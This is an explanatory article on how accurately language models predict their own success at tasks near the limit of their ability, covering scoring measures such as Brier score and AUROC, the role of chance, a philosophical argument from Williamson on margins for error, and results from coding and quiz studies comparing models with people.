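# How accurately language models predict their own success on tasks near the limit of their ability

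## What a self-forecast is and how it is scored

A self-forecast is a language model's stated probability that it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a given task. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that can also use tools (a command line, a file editor, a browser) over many steps is called an agent. People now give agents work that takes hours and that they would rather not check line by line, so they would like to know which tasks the agent will get right. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model, and researchers can compare its forecasts with the results when a test can determine whether the work succeeded.

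*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with an engineer who wants a coding agent to fix an error in an authentication service, which checks who is logging in. Before any code exists, she asks a second agent, running on the same model, to estimate the chance of success. It gives 72%, because the error message points directly to the problem and the fix follows patterns already in the code. The estimate rises to 78% while the coding agent works. Once the patch (the set of changes to the code) is complete, the estimate reaches 92%, with the comment that this is "a correct and complete fix", but the patch fails.

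One failure does not show that a forecaster is inaccurate, since an event with a probability of 92% still fails to happen about one time in twelve. Judging a forecaster requires many tasks and a scoring rule. It also requires considering when the forecaster was asked and what the right forecast would have been.

### Asking before, during and after the attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success before, during and after tasks. For the forecasts made beforehand, they used short Python problems. The prompt contained the problem, an instruction not to solve it, and a warning that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake", and the model had to reply with only a percentage. The model then attempted the problem in a separate session. For the forecasts made during and after tasks,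 they used software repairs with a limit of 70 tool calls, where each call is one command or script that the model runs. After every call, they asked the model in a status message how likely it was to resolve the issue with its remaining calls. When the model submitted its work, they asked how likely it was that the edits had resolved the issue.

A forecast made before an attempt helps a person decide whether to give the model the task at all. A forecast made partway through helps them decide whether to stop a run that is going wrong, and one made at the end helps them decide whether someone should review the result. The correct forecast also changes during the attempt. At the start, it can be based only on how often this model succeeds at this task. Later, it should rise or fall with what has happened so far. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained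 a small agent (Qwen2.5-7B) to print a confidence next to each action, and defines the target as the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything so far. The correctness of the current step is a poor target because a long task has many valid routes, so several different next steps may be fine.

A forecast made before the model attempts a task is the most useful kind to someone about to delegate that task, but it is also the hardest to obtain cleanly. Reasoning models write out long working, often hidden from the user, before they answer. If asked whether it could write a certain Python function, a reasoning model may write the function in the hidden working, check it, and report the result. It is then judging a finished answer rather than predicting its success, and telling it not to solve the problem may not prevent this. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning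 allowance to zero for the reasoning models in their single-step tests (Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1). They list this as a significant limitation, and it is, because people who pay for a reasoning model mostly leave the reasoning on.

Long tasks make it easier to get a forecast before the model has worked out a solution. A model can't repair a large, unfamiliar codebase by hidden reasoning alone; it has to open files and run tests, so a forecast made before the first edit also comes before the solution. Kaddour and colleagues let their advance forecaster read the code but blocked it from changing files or running anything, so that it could not try out a solution and then judge the result.

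In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They had the model produce 30 answers to each trivia question, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. If 20 were right, the training data held 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", which taught the model to give a P(IK) of about two thirds. The model gave this estimate through an extra output attached to the network. They also tried asking for it in plain words, as most later studies do, but saw no major gain in early experiments. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before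 the question. Once an answer had been produced, they used a second measure, P(True), which is the probability that a model assigns to that particular answer being correct. Later work extended these estimates from single answers to whole tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues accordingly speak of the "probability that I succeed".

### Success rates and the success boundary

The share of correct answers among those 30 samples estimates the model's *true success rate* on the question, which is the share of repeated attempts at one task that a given model gets right with given tools and a given budget. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) formally defines this rate as the limit of the fraction of correct responses as the number of runs on one question goes to infinity. The rate depends on the set-up as well as the task, so a longer time limit or a better search tool can change it even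 if the model stays the same. A high rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows the answer. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number names integers from 1 to 100 at random and is right about three times in four.

A language model can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, so it can have a success rate even on a fixed task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example. The open model Qwen3-32B was run twice on the same small change to Django, a Python framework for websites, at temperature 0, a setting that in theory removes all randomness. The two runs matched for 93 tokens (word fragments). Then one continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run looked in a single file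 and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

The *base rate* is the share of tasks in a test set that the model solves. When each task is run several times, it is the average of the tasks' success rates. Benchmarks report it as the score. The *success boundary*, or capability frontier, is the range of tasks that a model solves on some attempts and fails on others.

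A model can score 50% on a set of tasks even if none of them lie at the boundary of its ability. It might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case a forecaster who knew the model well could predict every result. A model with an even chance on every task would also score about 50%, but every task would then be at the boundary, and an equally well-informed forecaster could do no better than chance.

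Real test sets fall in between, and models with nearly equal scores can differ a good deal in how consistent their results are on the same task. In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), four models attempted simulated banking jobs eight times each. On the 25 jobs that involve a back-and-forth with a simulated colleague, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 44.0% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 42.5%. Opus had mixed outcomes on 16 of these jobs, always succeeded on 2 and never succeeded on 7. For Sol, the counts were 9, 5 and 11. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures, qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash succeeded in 58.9% and 59.4% of runs, but qwen3.7-max solved 50.7% of the tasks in all three of its runs and gemini-3.5-flash only 42.5%.

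A set of tasks can also have a 50% success rate while containing very few tasks near the limit of a model's ability. For one experiment, Barkan and colleagues wanted coding tasks on which each model would succeed half of the time overall. They drew equally from 271 tasks that every model in the study had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Some of these tasks may still have been uncertain for a particular model, but tasks that many models all solve or all fail are more likely to be very easy or very hard. Forecasts on such a set therefore test whether a model can tell easy tasks from hard ones, but reveal little about how well it predicts its success on tasks in between.

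A record of attempts shows only roughly which tasks are near the limit of a model's ability. A *mixed-outcome task* is one that a model has both solved and failed in its recorded attempts. With few attempts, a task near the limit can easily show only successes or only failures. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) makes this point about an agent built on a small model, E4B, which failed every attempt at 59% of 263 coding tasks. A task with a true success rate of 10% has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of going unsolved in eight runs, so a task recorded as never solved may still be one the model can sometimes solve.

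### Scoring the forecasts

A good forecaster needs both calibration and discrimination, and having one does not guarantee the other. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the tasks given a forecast of 80% should succeed. *Discrimination* is the ability to give successes higher forecasts than failures. Psychologists who study metacognition, or how people judge their own thinking, have long made this distinction. They call discrimination "sensitivity" (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026, *Metacognition in LLMs*).

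Take an invented model that makes one attempt at each of six tasks, with a forecast before each attempt.

| Task | Self-forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | success (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | failure (0) | 0.64 |
| C | 0.8 | success (1) | 0.04 |
| D | 0.7 | failure (0) | 0.49 |
| E | 0.6 | success (1) | 0.16 |
| F | 0.4 | failure (0) | 0.16 |

The *overconfidence gap* is the average self-forecast minus the base rate. The six forecasts add up to 4.2, an average of 0.70. The model solved three of the six tasks, a base rate of 0.50. The gap is +0.20, so the model is too optimistic by 20 percentage points on average. The measure is easy to read but crude, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A forecaster who gave 0 to every success and 1 to every failure would have a gap of zero on this set.

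*Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents most of that cancelling. It sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten, takes the absolute difference between the average forecast and the observed success rate in each bin, and averages these differences, giving fuller bins more weight. The result depends on how the bins are drawn, especially in small samples. For the six tasks, ECE is 0.20 with two bins, one for the three highest forecasts and one for the three lowest, but 0.37 with ten bins of equal width. Hathidara uses bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of predictions, so small differences in ECE between studies don't deserve much attention.

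The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, calculated without bins. Lower is better. The last column of the table adds up to 1.50, and dividing by six gives the invented model a score of 0.25. On this measure, its forecasts are no better than answering 50% every time, which always scores 0.25.

Squaring the error gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. If the true probability of success is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², a formula that Hathidara uses in reversed form as a training reward. The second term is zero only when p equals q. With a true probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.25 and a forecast of 1.0 scores 0.30. The first term comes from chance in the outcome itself, so the forecaster can't reduce it.

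Brier scores from different test sets are hard to compare because they depend on the base rate b, the share of tasks the model solves. A forecaster who always states b scores b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when the model solves half of the tasks and 0.09 when it solves a tenth. Kadavath and colleagues warn that their own Brier scores on school mathematics look good largely because the model got most of the questions wrong and gave them low forecasts.

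*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count half, as in the formula in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026). A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The six tasks give nine pairs of a success and a failure. Task A outranks all three failures, for 3 points. Task C ties with B and outranks D and F, for 2.5. Task E outranks only F, for 1. The total is 6.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.72.

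A forecaster that always states the base rate, here 50%, has an overconfidence gap of zero on the same six tasks. Its calibration error is also zero, because half of the tasks with a 50% forecast succeeded. But all nine pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, so they help with planning how many of the six jobs will need redoing but not with choosing which ones to hand over. Its Brier score is 0.25, the same as the invented model's, so the Brier score alone can't distinguish a forecaster that ranks tasks fairly well but is overconfident from one that can't rank them at all.

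The optimism is also easier to correct. Subtracting 0.2 from each of the model's forecasts closes the gap and lowers the Brier score to 0.21, while AUROC stays at 0.72 because the order of the forecasts has not changed. Anyone with a record of past results can make such a correction without changing the model. Kaddour and colleagues used a fitted curve instead of a flat subtraction to correct the forecasts that GPT-5.2-Codex gave after finishing its patches. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. AUROC had been 0.58, and rescaling cannot raise it without changing the order of the forecasts.

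Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found the opposite combination, good ranking with poor calibration. When they trained their 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) on trivia alone and tested it on arithmetic, AUROC was 0.93 but the Brier score was a mediocre 0.19. Adding arithmetic to the training lowered the Brier score to 0.04 and raised AUROC to 0.99. Reporting only one of the two scores would have given a very different impression of the same forecasts.

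AUROC, for its part, ignores calibration altogether, and it can look poor on boundary tasks even when the forecaster knows every true success rate.

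## Why success is harder to forecast near the boundary

Chance affects the outcome most when a task is near the limit of a model's ability, and no forecaster can remove that uncertainty. A small misjudgement of ability also changes the forecast more there, and a task the model can barely solve looks much like one it narrowly fails. Better self-knowledge would reduce these misjudgements but not the role of chance, so anyone who finds poor forecasts near the boundary still has to work out how much each contributes.

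### The part that chance decides

The expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)² for a true success rate of q and a forecast of p. If a model knows its true success rate and forecasts it, the second term is zero, but the first remains. The first term is 0.25 for a task the model solves half of the time, 0.09 at a success rate of 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) covers the general theory for a wide family of scoring rules. In that theory, the remaining term measures *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the outcome itself and not from the forecaster's ignorance.

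The variance of the outcome adds enough to the Brier score to hide serious forecasting errors. A forecaster who gives 50% to a task with a true success rate of 90% is off by 40 points and scores 0.25 on average, with 0.09 from the variance and 0.16 from the error. A perfect forecaster gets the same average score on a task with a true rate of 50%. Brier scores that rise near the boundary therefore don't show, on their own, that a model estimates its chances of success less accurately there.

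Repeated attempts at a task make it possible to separate the two terms. If a model makes n attempts and a share s of them succeed, then s(1 − s) × n/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the chance term. For example, if a model forecasts 0.8 and succeeds in four of eight attempts, its average Brier score is 0.34 and the estimated chance term is 0.29, which leaves 0.05 for the forecaster's error. Comparing 0.8 with the observed 0.5 would give a squared error of 0.09, which is too high because a model with a true success rate of 60% or 65% can easily succeed four times out of eight. The estimate for any one task is very noisy, so it is useful only when averaged over many tasks.

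How much of the outcome is still up to chance also depends on when the forecast is made. In the Django repair described earlier, two runs of the same model diverged when one looked in a single file and the other searched the whole directory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model makes each choice half of the time, and that the wide search succeeds in 90% of cases and the narrow one in 10%. Before the run, the best forecast is 50%, with an expected score of 0.25. Once the model has chosen, the best forecast is 90% or 10%, and the expected score falls to 0.09. A forecaster that watches the run can do better than any forecaster could in advance, if it recognises which choice matters.

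Chance also puts a ceiling on AUROC. Take two tasks with true rates x and y, where x is the larger, and a perfect forecaster who states both rates. The model attempts each task once. The forecaster ranks the pair correctly when the first task succeeds and the second fails, which has probability x(1 − y), and wrongly in the reverse case, which has probability y(1 − x). The difference between these probabilities is just x − y. Averaged over all pairs, it equals D, the average gap between the true rates of two randomly chosen tasks. The sum of the two probabilities averages 2b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. AUROC is the correct share of that sum, so for a perfect forecaster

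AUROC = 1/2 + D / (4b(1 − b)).

With a base rate of 0.5, the ceiling is 1/2 + D. If the true rates are spread evenly over a range of width w centred on 0.5, the average gap D between two of them is w/3, so the ceiling is 1/2 + w/3. That gives 0.83 for rates from 0 to 1, 0.67 for rates from 0.25 to 0.75, and 0.57 for rates from 0.4 to 0.6.

Medical statisticians have the same problem with scores that predict heart attacks and strokes. van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated 100,000 patients, gave each a risk, and drew the outcomes from those risks, so the risk score was correct by construction. Calibration was perfect every time, but AUROC and the Brier score changed with the distribution of risks. With risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%, AUROC was 0.83 and the Brier score was 0.17. With risks in a bell shape around 50%, AUROC fell to 0.67 and the Brier score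 rose to 0.23. With most risks close to 0 or 100%, AUROC was 0.93 and the Brier score was 0.10. Rounding the risks to the nearest 10% made almost no difference, so a forecaster loses little by answering in round numbers. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) gives another example with known probabilities, in which a single measurement follows one of two overlapping bell curves a standard deviation apart and the best attainable AUROC is about 0.76.

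Researchers usually call an AUROC below 0.6 poor, as van Dalen notes, but even a perfect forecaster can't reach 0.6 on tasks with true success rates between 40% and 60%. The choice of tasks can greatly change a forecaster's AUROC even when its knowledge stays the same. If a model always solves 40 of 100 tasks, never solves another 40 and solves the remaining 20 half of the time, a perfect forecaster has an AUROC of 0.98 on the whole set but 0.5 on the 20 uncertain tasks.

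*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because models often report confidence on the wrong scale, and AUROC ignores scale. This justifies using AUROC to compare two kinds of forecast on the same questions, but not to compare a full benchmark with its mixed-outcome tasks, because the highest achievable AUROC differs between them.

### Small errors about ability, large errors about success

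If success depends on the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty, a small error in estimating that ability should affect forecasts mainly for tasks near the model's limit. Similarly, a person who overestimates by 20 centimetres how far she can jump will still judge correctly whether she can clear a ditch half a metre wide or one ten metres wide. Her error matters only for ditches about as wide as she can jump.

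A common way to describe that dependence, familiar from the design of school and aptitude tests, is the logistic curve. Write m for ability minus difficulty. The success rate is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The unit of m is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. When m is 0, the success rate is 50%. Each extra logit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

Suppose a forecaster overestimates the model's ability by one logit on every task. If a task's true success rate is 0.50, the forecast is 0.73, an error of 23 points. If the true rate is 0.95, the forecast is 0.98, an error of 3 points, and if it is 0.05, the forecast is 0.125, an error of about 7.5 points. The error is largest in the middle of the range because the logistic curve is steepest there.

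The slope of the logistic curve at a success rate of q is q(1 − q), and it determines how far a small error in logits moves the forecast. The chance term in the Brier score is also q(1 − q). Both are largest at 50% and shrink towards the extremes, so their effects are easy to confuse in a plot of Brier scores against success rates. An overestimate of a full logit moves the forecast most when the true rate is 38%, raising it to 62%.

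The success rate at which forecast error peaks depends on the curve and on what the forecaster misjudges. If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds 93% of the time, the whole task succeeds 48% of the time. A forecaster who believes that each step succeeds 95% of the time will predict 60%. If the true figure for each step is 97%, the same two-point mistake turns a success rate of 74% into a forecast of 90%, which is a larger error on an easier task. If the true figure is 50%, the task succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and the mistake hardly raises the forecast. For long chains of steps, then, errors about reliability may do the most harm when the success rate is somewhat above 50%. The logistic example is still a fair guide to the general shape, because this sort of error has little effect on forecasts for tasks far beyond the model's ability.

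If a forecaster overestimates its margin by one logit on every task, its forecasts stay in the same order, and a fitted curve can correct them. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) proves that order-preserving changes like this one leave AUROC unchanged. Errors that vary from task to task are worse because they can erase real differences between tasks. Suppose two tasks have true success rates of 62% and 38%, and the forecaster underestimates its margin on the first by half a logit and overestimates it on the second by the same amount. Both forecasts are then 50%, and no later correction of the forecasts can separate them. The same errors on tasks with true rates of 98% and 95% would also produce nearly identical forecasts, but this would rarely matter because the true rates are only three percentage points apart.

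### Whether a model can know that it can solve a task

A forecaster can express uncertainty by giving a probability, but people handing work to a model often ask only whether it can do the job. An argument from the philosophy of knowledge, made by Timothy Williamson in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), applies to that yes-or-no question. Williamson argues against the idea that some conditions are *luminous*, which means that whenever someone is in such a condition, she is in a position to know that she is. Feeling cold seems like a good example of a luminous condition.

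Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument with an example. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends closely to whether she feels cold, so she knows that she feels cold whenever she can know it. The argument divides the morning into milliseconds and assumes a *margin-for-error* principle, under which a person knows that a condition holds only if it also holds in sufficiently similar cases. Her state one millisecond later is such a case.

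If feeling cold is luminous, then when she feels cold at dawn, she knows that she does. By the margin-for-error principle, she also feels cold a millisecond later. By luminosity she knows that too, so she feels cold a millisecond after that. Repeating these steps implies that she still feels cold at noon, which contradicts the description of her as feeling hot then. Williamson avoids the contradiction by rejecting luminosity. He concludes that at some moment she feels cold and isn't in a position to know it.

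The same argument applies to "I can solve this", where "can solve" means that the model's true success rate on the task is at least 50%. Suppose 10,001 tasks are ordered from trivial to impossible, with the success rate dropping by a hundredth of a percentage point from each task to the next. Suppose also that whenever the model can solve a task, it knows that it can. It can solve the first task, so it knows that it can, and by the margin-for-error principle it can also solve the second. After 10,000 such steps, we reach the conclusion that it can solve a task on which it always fails. So if the principle is true, there must be tasks that the model can solve without knowing that it can, and these are the ones just above the 50% line.

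The more finely a model can tell tasks apart, the closer to the boundary it can reliably forecast success. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson, 2013) illustrates this with someone reading an unmarked clock from a distance, who can know at most that the hand is within h steps of its actual position. Suppose that a model can estimate its success rate only to within 15 points (an invented figure), and that a task counts as solvable if the rate is at least 50%. If the true rate is 60%, the model can at best narrow it to between 45% and 75%, so it can't rule out that the task is unsolvable. It can rule that out only if the true rate is at least 65%.

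Even when a model knows that it can solve a task, it may have little assurance that it knows. On a task with a true success rate of 70%, the rate could be anywhere from 55% to 85% for all the model knows. That range contains 31 whole-number percentages, and the model would know that it can solve the task at only 21 of them. If all 31 are equally likely, the probability that it knows, given its own evidence, is about two thirds. Williamson shows that in other arrangements of cases this probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, even though the person does know.

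### Berker's objection and Srinivasan's defence

Most critics attack the margin-for-error principle, which is supported by the idea that knowledge must be *safe*, so a belief isn't knowledge if the believer could easily have held it falsely. Srinivasan gives the example of someone who looks out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining, unaware that a prankster has put up a screen showing rain. She would have believed the same if the rain had just stopped, so she doesn't know that it is raining.

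Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained* that safety is weaker than the margin-for-error principle, because it rules out false belief in similar cases without requiring the condition itself to hold in all of them. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold, none of her beliefs that morning is false. The margin principle would follow from safety if we added that whoever believes she feels cold at one moment still believes it at the next. But that assumption is like "one hair can't make the difference between bald and not bald", and applying it repeatedly leads to the absurd conclusion that she believes she feels cold at noon.

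Srinivasan replies that the argument requires only a *possible* case, very like the actual next moment, in which the woman still believes that she feels cold. Srinivasan's reason is that people tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. Someone who judges that a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles is disposed to judge the same of a jar of 999, whether or not they do so on a given day. Even if the woman's belief ends at exactly the right millisecond, it could easily have lasted a little longer, and that is enough to make it unsafe.

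Berker has a further objection, which matters more for feelings than for tasks. Some philosophers hold that a person who reflects carefully must believe she feels cold exactly when she does. If so, the belief can never outlast the feeling, and Srinivasan's reply fails. Williamson answers by applying safety to degrees of confidence, so that a person doesn't know a condition holds if she is almost as confident in a similar case where it fails. Berker finds this far too strict. He imagines someone whose confidence that she feels cold rises and falls exactly with the feeling, and who crosses the threshold for belief at the moment the feeling crosses the threshold for cold. Her beliefs seem as reliable as they could be. He compares her with a light that turns red when a room passes a set temperature. People rightly rely on such lights, even though no real light changes colour in an instant.

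Srinivasan thinks the person in Berker's example is a rather bad judge. Someone who matched confidence to the strength of a sensation would be 20% confident that a filling glass is at least half full when it is a fifth full. Srinivasan's better judge watches a glass drain and is close to 0% confident that it is at least half empty until it nearly is. The judge's confidence then rises to 80%, the threshold for belief, at exactly the halfway point. Just before that point, the judge is 79% confident of something false and would sometimes act on it. Srinivasan concludes that this judge doesn't know at the halfway point either. This is a judgement about a case, and a reader with Berker's intuitions about reliability needn't share it. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, also argues that Williamson uses the wrong form of the safety rule and that the correct one might not rule out luminosity.

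Only part of the dispute about feelings applies to tasks. Believing that one can solve a programming problem doesn't make it so, and a test suite can show that the belief is false. Berker's opponents would have to rule out a close tie between belief and fact for feelings, but no such tie exists for tasks, so the argument needs only the simpler version of safety, which is about outright belief. The argument still depends on Srinivasan's empirical premise. For a language model, this premise would mean that the model tends to give similar answers about tasks of nearly equal difficulty, or at least could easily have done so. Random variation in a model's answers supports the premise, because the model could then easily have said "yes" to the slightly harder task.

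Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that the margin-for-error argument fails when the quantity in question is the same in all close cases. A particular model with particular tools has a fixed success rate on a particular task, so if only cases with that same model and task count as close, the rate never varies and no margin for error follows. The argument works if close cases include neighbouring tasks that the forecaster can't tell apart from this one. That seems the natural reading for someone who gives a model one task after another, but the argument depends on choosing it.

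### Ignorance without miscalibration

The argument concerns knowledge of a yes-or-no fact, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't follow that a forecaster's probabilities must be wrong. Williamson himself, in *Probability and Danger* (2009), describes safety as "modal, not probabilistic, in structure", meaning that it depends on what could easily have happened, not on how often it happens.

*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* uses the example of a doctor to distinguish random error from systematic error. Eighty per cent of patients with a certain set of symptoms have hepatitis, and she is 80% confident that the patient in front of her has it. Her error is random because nothing in her evidence can settle whether he does. She would also have systematic error if more or less than 80% of the patients to whom she gives that probability turned out to have the disease.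 She has no systematic error, so she is calibrated.

Near the boundary, a model can be perfectly calibrated even if it can't distinguish the tasks it will usually pass from those it will usually fail. Suppose that its true success rate is 45% on half of a set of tasks and 55% on the other half, and that it predicts 50% for all of them. Its calibration is perfect because half of its attempts succeed. Predicting the true rate for each task would improve its scores only slightly, lowering its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.2475 and raising its AUROC from 0.5 to 0.55.

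Williamson's own model creates a complication. In an appendix, he examines a principle close to calibration: given that the probability of something on one's evidence is c, its probability should be c. He proves that for a finite set of cases, each with some initial probability, the principle holds only if the cases fall into separate groups, with a forecaster confusing cases within a group but never across groups. Margins for error overlap, so they violate the principle. Suppose a language model faces one of three equally likely tasks. It can solve the easy and middling tasks but not the hard one, and it can tell easy from hard but neither from middling. If the task is easy, the model can rule out the hard one, so it is certain of success. If the task is middling, it can rule out nothing and gives a probability of two thirds. If the task is hard, it can rule out only the easy one and gives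 a probability of one half, even though it always fails at the tasks that get this forecast.

So a forecaster who derives its probabilities from what it knows, in Williamson's sense, can be badly miscalibrated. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* argues that an ideally rational agent would never show such a pattern, because the pattern is itself information. In practice, an outsider could learn from a record of results that "one half" means failure, and adjust, so the margin for error doesn't make miscalibration inevitable.

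### Two error patterns to look for

Misjudged ability and general optimism can produce the same overconfidence gap, but they should cause errors on different tasks. The table compares the expected Brier scores of a perfect forecaster, one who overestimates ability by one logit, and one who predicts an 80% chance of success on every task.

| True success rate | Score of a perfect forecaster | Forecast with ability one logit too high | Its score | Score of a flat 80% forecast |
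|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

If a model misjudges its ability, the gap between its forecast and its true success rate should be largest near the boundary and small on tasks it nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If it is optimistic about every task, the gap should be largest on hopeless tasks. In the table, it is 75 points in the top row and 30 points at a true rate of 50%. If the model is more mildly optimistic and forecasts 20 points above its true rate, the gap is the same on hopeless and uncertain tasks and shrinks only as the forecast approaches 100%.

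The Brier score alone can't reveal the first pattern, since a perfect forecaster's score also peaks at 50%. A better test is to have the model attempt each task many times and compare its forecast with the measured success rate. The average error within a group of tasks isn't enough, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. A model that is one logit too high on half of its even-chance tasks and one logit too low on the rest forecasts 73% and 27%, which average 50%. The squared errors would reveal the problem after subtracting the estimated contribution of chance. Experiments that sort tasks by how often a model solves them can therefore distinguish the two patterns, though many have measured only the average gap.

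## Forecasts before single-step coding and reasoning tasks

In the simplest test of self-forecasting, a model estimates its probability of succeeding at a short task and then gets one attempt. Barkan and colleagues ran this test on all 1,140 problems in BigCodeBench, a set of Python exercises. Each exercise describes a function to write, the libraries it should import and an example of its use, and a solution must pass every test case. They tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and 2025, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

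Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt warned that a failure would be very costly, which should have lowered the forecasts if it affected them at all. Most models still did better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. Barkan and colleagues chart each model's overconfidence gap and AUROC but don't print the values.

Some of that ranking is easy, because all the original models solved 271 of the problems and all failed another 193. Ranking these problems, which make up about two fifths of the set, takes only a sense of which problems are easy or hard for language models in general. The other 676 problems, which some models solved and others failed, better test whether a model can judge its own ability. The published AUROCs cover the whole set, so they don't show how well the models ranked these 676.

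Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks of coding, science and general knowledge. Among the Claude models, the overconfidence gap shrank with every step up in capability, and AUROC seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend on either measure. The Claude models' AUROC started low, however, and most of them had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

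A shrinking gap is weak evidence of better self-knowledge, because better coding alone can produce it. A model that always predicts an 80% chance of success becomes less overconfident as its success rate rises. The AUROC trend doesn't have this weakness, but it is based on a handful of models from one company. More recent work gives little reason to expect accuracy and calibration to improve together. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) asked 15 frontier models for their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable, and found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

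### The objection about hidden reasoning

The main objection to the coding experiment is that it switched off hidden reasoning, which is unlike normal use and may have made the reasoning models look more overconfident than they are. The forecasting prompt mentioned "a single attempt" but didn't say that the model would have to work without reasoning. A model that accurately forecast its normal performance would therefore look overconfident if it did worse without reasoning. This can't fully explain the overconfidence, because the models with no reasoning mode were overconfident too.

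Barkan and colleagues reply that their experiment on long software repairs avoids the problem because it included models with reasoning switched on. Reasoning models forecast no better than the others in that experiment. This is a good answer for long tasks, but it doesn't show how well a reasoning model would forecast on short problems if it could reason before forecasting.

For short problems, though, advance forecasts may not have much practical importance. Once a model has reasoned through a short exercise, the user might as well ask for the answer and a confidence in it. The forecasts are mainly useful to researchers, as a clean test of how well a model can predict its success from the task alone.

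### People and models on the same questions

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks, which provided the human forecasts that Barkan and colleagues lacked. In one task, 164 people tried to identify 20 quick sketches, and two chatbots did the same 30 times each. In another, 110 people answered 22 trivia questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Another 110 people answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether its women's basketball team had better grades than the men's. Four chatbots took each of these two quizzes 100 times in early 2025.

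After a short practice round with feedback, everyone predicted their total score. They also rated their confidence in each answer as they gave it. The AUROC values in the table come from those ratings, so only the predicted scores are advance forecasts.

| Task | Forecaster | Predicted score | Actual score | Gap (percentage points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (out of 20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | +4 | 0.79 |
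| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | +4 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | +46 | 0.74 |
| Trivia (out of 22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | −2 | 0.50 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | +15 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | +22 | 0.62 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | −9 | 0.65 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | +7 | 0.48 |
| University (out of 30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | +8 | 0.52 |
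| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | +21 | 0.54 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | +4 | 0.58 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | −1 | 0.52 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | +13 | 0.54 |

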